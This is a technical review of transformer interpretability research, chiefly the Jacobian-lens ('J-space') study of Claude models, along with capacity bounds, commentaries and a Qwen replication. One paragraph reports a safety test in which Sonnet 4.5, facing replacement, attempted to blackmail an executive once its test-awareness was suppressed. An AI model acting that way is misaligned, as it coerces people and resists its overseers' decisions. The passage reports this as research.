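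Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering prompts uses the activations at every position, not only the last. For each position in turn, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed activation. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small perfectly, in 28 seconds on average. They leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. Later layers can't search this way because they have fixed weights and one pass in which to extract what they need, so the bounds on decoding are more relevant to working capacity than the number of bits. The injectivity result is still useful for interpreting failures, because when a model fails to recall an item, its activations probably still contain some trace of it.

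### Moving information between positions

The limits so far concern a single vector, but attention also has limits in transferring information between positions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means using the result of one lookup to do another. For example, a model is given a prompt that lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and then everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and must give the profession of John's mother. If g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

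Let each function assign one of n values to each of n items. Consider a single attention layer with H heads, each of which outputs h numbers with p bits of precision. The theorem states that the layer cannot answer every such question if

H(h + 1)p < n log₂ n

The probability of a wrong answer, averaged over all functions and questions, is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the difference between the two sides.

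The proof splits the prompt among three imaginary people: Faye has the sentences about f, Grace has those about g, and Xavier has the question. The output of an attention head at Xavier's position is a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. Faye can add up her sentences' share of each sum and send Xavier the totals. For each head, that takes h numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator, or H(h + 1)p bits in total for H heads at p bits per number.

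These totals depend on the question, which names John, but not on Grace's sentences, which name his mother. Faye's message must therefore let Xavier answer correctly whoever the mother is. There are n^n possible functions f, and it takes n log₂ n bits to specify one. If the message is shorter, at least two functions produce the same message. Those functions give different answers for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.

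Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer with 128 outputs each. At 16-bit precision, the left side is 32 × 129 × 16, or 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, a single layer of this size must give a wrong answer at least 17% of the time. The guaranteed minimum error rate never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

The theorem allows unlimited computation on the combined outputs of the heads, and it assumes that Faye's message uses its bits perfectly, which a weighted average is unlikely to do. Real layers could therefore fail on much shorter lists. However, the theorem treats f as completely random, and a more regular function would take fewer bits to specify.

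The more important restriction is that the result applies only to a single layer. With two layers, the first can copy Helen's name into the vector at the question, and the second can use that name to look up her profession. A single layer can also do this if the model writes the name down as an intermediate step. For a long chain of look-ups, Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer must write at least on the order of √(n/(Hhp)) steps. They describe such results as warnings about tasks that are difficult for the architecture.

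Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the approach to deeper models. They prove that a model with L layers cannot compose a certain sequence of L functions over a prompt of n tokens if Hhp is at most n^(2^(−4L)). A small model can do the task easily with one more layer or with L steps of written reasoning. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture, but the bound applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For a two-layer model with heads like those of Llama-3.1-8B, n would have to be at least 2^4,096. The result still shows that depth and width are not interchangeable, since an extra layer can do what would otherwise take an enormous increase in width.

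### A model of limited bandwidth

To study the limits on information flow through attention, *Lost in Transmission* defines a simplified machine called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. The input is cut into two parts at an arbitrary point. The machine must compute its answer from the second part plus two things from the first:

- a summary of at most a bits, which the machine has to prepare without seeing the second part
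- at most b individual tokens, which it selects after seeing the second part

The machine has unlimited computing power on both sides of the cut, but it must succeed wherever the cut falls. The paper calls a problem easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if those values have to grow with the length.

Finding the item at a given place in a list is easy, because one selected token is enough. Checking whether two strings are identical is also easy. It takes one bit and one token, because a single mismatch shows that the strings differ, and the machine can select it. Deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has more ones than zeros is hard, because the summary has to contain a running count, which takes about log₂ n bits for a string of length n. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is also hard, because the first part of the input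 may contain many fragments of paths, and nothing in it shows which of them the second part will join.

The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, without written reasoning, on 100 random examples of each problem at each length. They generally did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard problems of length 200, no model did better than guessing. The same pattern appeared in more natural tasks. The models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

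The results fit the theory, but the theory does not predict failure at that length. Storing a count up to 200 takes only eight bits, and a single activation can hold thousands. The width of the vector therefore cannot explain the failures, and the models may not have learned to count reliably in one pass. The paper proposes that models have a small "effective bandwidth" and says its cause is unknown.

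Which problems count as hard also depends on how one idealises attention. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) analyses a class of idealised transformers whose use of position follows simple local and repeating patterns. In these transformers, only about log N bits of information can pass from the first half of an input of length 2N to the second. That is enough to keep a running count but not to check whether the two halves are identical, which is easy for a BAPO. A BAPO can compare any two positions directly because it has perfect information about each token's position, which real transformers lack.

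Written reasoning removes the bandwidth limit in theory. *Lost in Transmission* proves that a BAPO with a two-bit summary and three selected tokens can solve any problem a computer can solve, if it can write down intermediate steps. The BAPO writes out the full contents of a simple computer's memory after every operation, so the number of steps can be impractically large. In the experiments, OpenAI's o3 did extremely well on the hard problems with no limit on the length of its reasoning, often using thousands of tokens. The other models improved only modestly when they could reason for up to about 250 words.

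## A small set of reportable representations, and what happens when it is altered

To find out which parts of an activation a trained model uses, researchers alter one part and check whether the model's answer changes. A bound on what a vector can hold doesn't show this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports many such experiments on Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The group looked for representations that a model could put into words if asked. Altering these representations also changed how the model reasoned silently, even though they account for no more than a tenth of the variance in its activations.

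### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving an activation slightly in that direction makes the model, on average, more disposed to produce the token now or later. Building the lens takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the activation h at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Calculate how a very small change in h would alter the last layer's activations at position t and at every later position t′. For very small changes this relationship is linear, so a d × d matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it.
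3. Average these matrices over positions and over many texts. The Anthropic group used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
4. Multiply the average by the unembedding matrix, W_U.

In symbols, the average is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

and the J-lens vectors are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. To read an activation, one multiplies it by J_ℓ, applies the model's usual normalisation and then W_U, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

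The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose a small step in one direction raises the score of "red" by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens leaves this direction out. A direction that raises the score by only 0.2 in every text keeps its full effect of 0.2.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to intermediate activations, as Joshi and colleagues did. This assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth, which is reasonable near the end of the network but a poor assumption earlier on. On one prompt where the model must identify Mars before it can answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58 (Gurnee and colleagues number layers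 from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth).

The group also compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the concept more often on all six, though its lead was modest on two-step factual questions and word association. On the two-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the logit-lens direction. The J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. The group considers this an advantage because a lens that predicts the answer early tends to hide the steps before it.

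### Sparse, but not confined to a few dimensions

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so almost any activation can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors. The J-space contains only the activations that combine a few of these vectors with nonnegative weights. If the limit is k vectors, each set of k vectors defines a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The group usually sets k at 25 or less, because about that many vectors are active at once. With k = 25 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there would be roughly 10^100 cones.

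The five pentagon directions from the earlier example show why such a set can be small without being low-dimensional. If k = 1, the set consists of five rays from the origin. The rays span the plane, but almost no points in the plane lie on them. Likewise, in the layers where the J-space seems to operate, the J-lens vectors spread over most of the residual stream's dimensions. The high effective rank of most residual streams is therefore compatible with a J-space.

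Those working layers run from about 38 to 92. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise and the J-lens vectors lie close to a small linear subspace. Around layer 38 the vectors spread out, each reading becomes concentrated on a few tokens, and the same concept starts to stay at the top of the list from one position to the next. After about layer 92, the readings mostly give the token the model is about to produce.

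All of these signs depend on the lens, which might fail in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and measured where the resulting activation lay between those for the two unmixed names. In early layers, the activation moved gradually with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. So something does change at that depth, but the whole activation switches, not just the part in the J-space.

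### Swapping one concept for another

The group's main intervention exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for, say, soccer and rugby. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the activation's coordinates along them, c = V⁺h. If σ(c) is the same pair of coordinates in reverse order, the altered activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

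If an activation had coordinates of 3 for soccer and 0.5 for rugby, swapping them would give it 0.5 for soccer and 3 for rugby. When the group asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the model said "Soccer" before the swap and "Rugby" after it.

This result is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. A harder test is whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well, so Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

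They did something similar for two-step questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Here the model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. For each unspoken concept, they averaged activations over several prompts that implied it in different ways, subtracted the average for all the concepts, and split the result using 25 J-lens vectors. The table gives the success rates for swapping each part:

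| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item among the five likeliest words | Two-step questions: new answer is the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

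The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming test, and roughly 10% to 15% in the two-step test. Most of the difference between the activations for two concepts therefore has little direct influence on these answers.

The group rescaled every change to the same size. The J-space part has 6% to 7% of a vector's variance, and so about a quarter of its length, which means that rescaling enlarged it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore show that the J-space part has far more effect per unit of length, but they don't show each part's share of the effect in normal use. The last row of the table is better evidence about the route, because the remainder lost almost all its effect when the concept could not enter the J-space.

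On a separate set of 50 two-step questions, swapping J-lens vectors produced the new answer on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing "spider" with "ant", for example, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8" and the swap therefore changes the answer directly.

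The group also changed a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the model ended the line with "the morning light" instead, changing the adjective to suit a word it had not yet written.

### One concept, many uses

If the J-space works as a shared store, changing one concept in it should affect every computation that uses that concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts that asked different things about the same item. When they replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent on the prompts that asked for them. They tested 16 relations, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per relation. The right answer for the new item ranked first on 76 of 192 trials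 (40%), and on 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap.

These rates are well below 100%. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with. The rates were highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in the same store along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

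In the working layers, the MLP blocks also amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, while they amplify the output directions of single neurons about as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads copies J-lens vectors from one position to another with unusual strength and accuracy. Switching off the top 1% of heads by this measure changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But it reduced the model's ability to report a concept inserted earlier in the text from 54% to 9%.

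### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A model can use information that is absent from the J-space, and it can leave information in the J-space unused. Two experiments distinguish these cases.

For the first, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on eight short passages, each in an identifiable language. They then replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with another language's vector at the positions of the question. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there did not show that the model was using it.

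Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still have used the unaltered Spanish passage to decide how to continue. The other experiment is stronger in this respect because it altered every position. It used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such a passage, a model has to track how many characters are on the line. While the model did this, the J-space contained almost no number words, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the length of the line, the model put numbers into the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When the model was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

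What enters the J-space therefore depends on the task. Explicit instructions can also put a concept there. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top reading partway through the word "crookedly". This control is crude, because mentioning a concept worked nearly as well as telling the model to think about it, and telling the model not to think about it did little to keep it out.

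Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that survive these swaps "automatic" and tasks that do not "flexible". They acknowledge that they cannot predict which kind a new task will be. They suggest independence from the J-space as a working definition of "automatic" for language models, but the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition.

### Removing the strongest vectors

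Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, the group removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors, at every position and over a range of layers. They kept the component for any token that was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, to avoid deleting the word the model was about to output.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less. The results on a wider set of tasks were as follows:

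| Little or no effect, even over the widest range of layers | Performance well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Two-step factual questions |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

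School mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its working.

The group interprets the split as one between shallow judgements and flexible reasoning, but the tasks also differ in a simpler way. In the tasks the model could still do, it only had to choose a label or find an answer in the prompt, while most of those it failed required it to produce words that weren't in the prompt. The trivia result fits the group's interpretation poorly, because the group elsewhere lists one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks. Removing vectors tied to words could make it harder for the model to produce new content, whether or not the task needs several steps of reasoning.

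Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe two smaller experiments that suggest more specific roles, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In the first, a passage implied a concept such as France without naming it, and the model had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the implied concept from the early working layers hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but when the model had to name a different one, it mistakenly named the implied concept about five times as often. In the second, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

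Results that depend on longer generated text are harder to interpret. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that faces replacement and has found compromising information about the executive responsible. The unaltered model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. After Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in the commentary that removing the vectors may only have stopped the model from writing those words. Their absence from its written reasoning would then affect what it wrote afterwards.

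### A replication on an open model

Nanda and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, from 25 texts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, and is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. The individual experiments gave mixed results:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
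| Swapping an item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Separate bands of layers | Present, but less distinct, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
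| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-step result matters most, because these questions provide the main evidence that a model computes with a concept it never states. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a direction meaning "capital city", a model could find the general idea of France and the request for a capital in parallel, then add them. Swapping France for China would change the answer without any second step of reasoning. In that case, swapping the intermediate concept should have no advantage over swapping the answer at any depth. Claude showed this advantage in the working layers, but Qwen did not.

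Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from the use of a weaker model. These explanations are plausible but untested, so the evidence for silent reasoning through the J-space still comes largely from Claude models.

The Qwen experiments also show how much the lens depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including several that mean "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the readings at ambiguous sentences, such as a line of prose that breaks off like verse. When the group pushed activations away from these tokens, the model sometimes missed jokes. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of recognising the pun. The group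 chose the prompts by hand and calls the findings preliminary. A model without such tokens might perform the same operation, but the J-lens would have no vector for it.

### What the lens selects

Nanda suggests that the way models recall facts could explain why directions that make a model say a word are also useful for reasoning. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before the later text shows which ones are relevant. Many later computations may use "basketball", so it is efficient to store the concept along the same direction every time. Saying the word is one of those computations, and the J-lens finds the direction through that use.

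Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give a more general description of what the averaging keeps. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one later position, and let v be a direction of length 1. Three quantities determine how strongly the lens responds to v:

- a(v), the magnitude, is the average length of the effect Kv over all contexts and later positions.
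- ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of that length which remains after averaging the effects over later positions within each context.
- ρ_c(v) is the fraction of the result which remains after averaging over contexts.

Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the three quantities together cancels the intermediate averages and leaves the length of the lens's response:

‖Jv‖ = ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v)

The lens therefore responds most strongly to directions whose effects are large and consistent across positions and contexts. For example, a direction that always has the same effect of length 1 gives a response of 1. A direction whose effect has length 10 and is constant across positions, but points the opposite way in 48% of contexts, gives a response of only 10 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 0.4. Each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of these directions, weighted by how strongly each one's effect at the last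 layer matches the token's row in the unembedding matrix.

None of the three quantities depends on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. The first direction always has the same effect, while the second direction's effect reverses at each successive position and between contexts, so it averages to zero. The lens selects only the first direction. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 99 along the second, the selected direction explains 1% of the variance. Swapping the variances raises this to 99% without changing the lens.

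The small share of variance in Claude's J-space is therefore compatible with the theory, but it is little evidence about capacity, because the amount of variance in a set of directions does not determine how many items it carries. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features least aligned with the J-space were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, and took this as support for a division between automatic and flexible processing. Under the theory, the averaging could also explain this finding. Features of this kind often change from word to word, so the averaging would suppress them even if the model used them in flexible reasoning.

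Ostrow and colleagues tested their predictions on small two-layer transformers that had learned to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. They varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed and how much its meaning depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in nearly the order the theory predicted, though the results for context were noisier. They did not test the ranking in language models, but in four open ones they found that the average Jacobian had a quite different spectrum from individual Jacobians, so the lens does not describe how a model processes a typical text. The theory explains which directions the lens finds but does not address whether they form a workspace.

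### Whether the set is a workspace

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's 1988 account of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and a shared workspace with limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the same functions, but take no position on whether models have experiences. They say they have not found separate specialised processors, and that within a forward pass a transformer has no feedback loops like those thought to sustain the workspace in the brain.

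Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory, welcome the parallel but list gaps in it. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly and competes with other information for access. Their first draft asked for evidence of such a threshold in the model, and the Anthropic group then added the experiment with blended country names. Dehaene and colleagues accept that the experiment shows a rapid move to one interpretation, but consider it unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble those in people.

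Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, object to an earlier step in the argument. In their commentary, they accept that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with, but argue that a workspace also needs something to unite the set, such as competition for entry or shared mechanisms that carry its contents to the rest of the network. The J-lens may instead pick out unrelated representations, some useful in arithmetic and others in writing stories, that have little in common except that they influence later words. The broad influence of J-lens vectors would be weak evidence against this, because the method is designed to find influential directions.

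The specialised attention heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism. But the reported scores are averages, and Butlin and colleagues note that each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. The Anthropic group acknowledges that it does not know how information enters the set. For working capacity, this gap matters more than the comparison with consciousness, because a limit on one shared store would affect all tasks, while separate stores could each have their own limit.

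The lens also misses part of what any such store contains, because it has vectors only for single tokens. For "blackmail", it shows only "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap by building vectors for about 12,700 common words from the average activations just before each word. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed its answer from Russian to German, whereas swapping the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not. However, the word vectors sometimes show the final answer too early and miss the steps before it. Even a complete list of concepts would also not show how the model links them.

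## How many concepts the reportable set holds at once

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two very different figures for the capacity of the J-space. A typical activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains about 25 active J-lens vectors. But when the model reads a list of unrelated words, only one or two of the words appear in the J-lens readings at a single layer. The figures differ largely because several vectors can belong to one idea. The list result is closer to working capacity, but it may understate how much the model could hold, because nothing required the model to remember the words.

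### Counting active vectors

Every activation overlaps a little with the J-lens vector for every token, mostly by accident. To find the vectors that matter, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from as few of them as possible, using a method called gradient pursuit:

1. Find the J-lens vector that lines up best with the part of the activation that is still unexplained.
2. Add it to the set and readjust the weights of all the vectors chosen so far, keeping every weight at zero or above.
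3. Subtract the weighted sum from the activation and repeat with what remains.

This gives a less repetitive list than ranking tokens by score. If an activation points exactly along the vector for "ocean", the token "sea" will probably score highly too. But once the method subtracts the "ocean" component, nothing remains of the activation, so "sea" is not added to the list.

Each additional vector improves the reconstruction a little, even if it is random, so the group ran the same procedure on an equally large set of random directions. Occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors added before the next one improves the reconstruction less than the next random direction does. It was near zero in the first third of the network, then rose to a median of about 25 and stayed there through the working layers (about layers 38 to 92). It also varied between contexts.

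Random directions can explain a surprising amount. The following rough calculation assumes 100,000 random directions and gives the share of an activation's squared length that the best ones explain by chance:

| Dimensions | Best direction | 25th-best direction | Best 25 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 4,096 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 0.2% | 0.15% | 4% |

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a 25th J-lens vector would count as active if it explained more than about 0.3%. In a model twice as wide, the vector would need to explain only half as much, so occupancies from models of different widths are not directly comparable, even if researchers follow the same procedure.

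### The share of variance

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in activations these vectors explain. At five working layers, they took as many J-lens vectors as the median occupancy and subtracted the variance explained by the same number of random directions from the variance explained by the J-lens vectors. The difference never exceeded 10%. For 25 vectors, that is an average of at most 0.4% each, which means that many of the active vectors must be weak.

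The group treats this small share as a sign of limited capacity, although variance is not a count of items.

The share might also be larger with a richer vocabulary. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the group built an "oracle lens", which describes an activation with short phrases instead of single tokens. One model proposes the phrases and another converts each phrase into a vector. On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance after the researchers rescaled the activations to even out their spread. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10% because of the rescaling and the different model.

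The group also checked whether the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature lined up strongly with a small number of J-lens vectors. At most about 15% of the features did, excluding those that mainly cause the model to output a particular word next. This percentage describes the range of concepts that could appear in the J-space, not how many appear together. In a dictionary of a million features, 15% would be 150,000.

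### Lists of related and unrelated words

An occupancy of 25 need not mean 25 concepts, because several vectors may jointly represent one. To measure capacity in a way that depends less on the number of vectors per concept, the group gave the model lists of 80 comma-separated words. They applied the J-lens at each comma and counted a list word as present if it was among the 25 highest-ranked tokens at any working layer. This rank cut-off of 25 is separate from the occupancy of 25.

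In a list of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at each comma. This number stayed flat as the list continued, because only the most recent few words remained. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were present. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model increases its effective capacity by storing different concepts in different layers. However, the six words may not all be available at once, because the MLP block at layer 80 can read only the activation that reaches it, and a word that ranked highly at layer 45 may have faded by then.

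By contrast, when the list came from a single category, the readings included nearly all 80 words in the category within the first few words of the list, even those the model had not yet read. After only "shark", they already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Each layer's reading covers only its top 25 words, so the category must have been spread over at least four layers.

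These readings look much more like a topic, which activates the vectors for many of its members, than a memory of 80 words. A record of a list has to distinguish the words on the list from other words of the same kind, and a word's presence in the readings does not do this. Specifying which 8 of 80 animals appeared takes about 35 bits, but specifying which of four categories the list belongs to takes only 2. In principle, the model could still mark the words it had read by giving their vectors greater strength, which a count based on rank would miss.

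Some of the unread words among the 80 may also be guesses about what comes next. The group acknowledges that predictions of the next word sometimes appear in the working layers. A list of animals is likely to continue with another animal, which gives the model a basis for guessing that it lacks when the words are unrelated.

### What happens when the subject changes

When eight colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the readings after the first colour, and most of the animals disappeared. The group also tested lists made of four blocks, each with 20 words from one category. Each category appeared in the readings when its block began, stayed until the next block began, and then disappeared within a few words. Individual words stayed in the readings long after the model had read them if the category did not change, so it was the change of category that displaced them rather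 than the amount of text since they appeared.

Using ranks probably exaggerates this effect. If the strength of the vector for "tiger" stays at 2 while 30 colour vectors rise from 0 to 3, "tiger" drops out of the top 25. To show that the model had discarded the animals, researchers would need to measure the strength of each animal's vector directly, or test whether later layers could still use it.

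The limit of about six unrelated words is harder to explain this way. The group sampled 14 working layers, whose top-25 lists have 350 places in total. Other tokens may take many of these places, but there is room for far more than six of the unrelated words.

### Competition between two readings

The experiment with blended country names provides another kind of evidence about what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. For countries A and B, let h_A and h_B be the activations for the two unmixed names, and let h(α) be the activation when a proportion α of the embedding comes from A. The position of the activation between the two is

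s(α) = (h(α) − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

This is 0 at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1. If the model passed the mixture along unchanged, s would rise steadily with α.

The group measured how much α had to change for s to go from 10% to 90%. This range shrank steeply between about layers 21 and 42, and the J-space part of the activation reached its sharpest transition earlier than the rest.

They then looked at the most ambiguous blend for each pair. An average s of 0.5 could mean that the activation was midway between A and B in every sentence, or that it was close to A in half of them and close to B in the other half. In early layers, s was close to 0.5 in most sentences. About halfway through the network, s for the J-space part was close to 0 or 1 in most sentences, while s for the rest of the activation was still near 0.5 in many. By the middle of the working layers, s was close to 0 or 1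 for both parts in most sentences.

The model therefore settles on one reading at about the depth where the J-space begins to operate, and the J-space part settles first. This would fit with the two countries competing for entry into the J-space. But the transition starts to sharpen well before layer 38, and the group did not intervene to test whether entry causes the transition.

The two readings are also incompatible, because a single word in these sentences cannot name both France and China. A network that corrected corrupted input would have to settle on one even if it had unlimited room. The experiment is evidence that interpretations compete, but it does not show that unrelated concepts compete for space. Dehaene and Naccache propose testing this more directly by checking whether holding one concept makes it harder for another to enter.

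### Twenty-five vectors or a few ideas

Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 concepts would be far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. They argue that the figure of 25 is probably inflated because the J-lens describes everything in terms of output tokens. Many of the active vectors are redundant or represent different aspects of the same object or scene. They suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind" or context instead of dozens of independent items.

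One concept can produce several active vectors. Suppose a concept's direction lies halfway between two token vectors that are 60° apart. The first vector explains cos² 30°, or 75%, of the concept's squared length, and the second explains the remaining 25%. Both easily pass the comparison with random directions, so the occupancy is 2, although the activation contains only one concept.

The list experiment, which the group added after Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft, supports their argument. They now describe the J-space as holding many tokens but only a few coherent ideas. A topic such as "animals" could account for dozens of related words in the readings, while unrelated words appear only one or two at a time.

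One or two words per layer is not directly comparable with Cowan's estimate of about four, which comes from tests in which people try to remember the items. Sonnet 4.5 was only reading, and it didn't need to keep old words in the activation at each comma because attention could retrieve them from the context. The experiment shows how many unrelated words the model normally keeps in reportable form, so the model's maximum could be higher.

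### Concepts without a token of their own

The vocabulary can also make the count too low. In the same set of commentaries, Butlin and colleagues argue that the model's real workspace may contain concepts for which the J-lens has no vector, such as a sheepdog, or a dog that does something as distinct from a dog that something happens to. The vocabulary also contains several tokens with the same meaning, such as "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien", which could make the count too high. The occupancy of 25 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of concepts.

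A single-token lens such as the J-lens can miss concepts that are longer than one token. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 126 questions, each with a known, unspoken intermediate concept one to four tokens long. The J-lens found one-token concepts well but did much worse as the concepts became longer. Their whole-word vectors, such as the one for Tchaikovsky, worked about equally well at every length.

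In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) developed a method that needs no fixed list of concepts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the unspoken concept is "black hole", but the J-lens showed only "black", ranked eighth.

The Concept Lens prompts the model to complete such fragments, which produces candidate phrases such as "black hole". To get a vector for each phrase, it inserts the phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it, then adds an unrelated sentence about Paris. It subtracts the normal activations from those over the Paris sentence and averages the result. It then compares each vector with the original activation and ranks the phrases alongside ordinary tokens.

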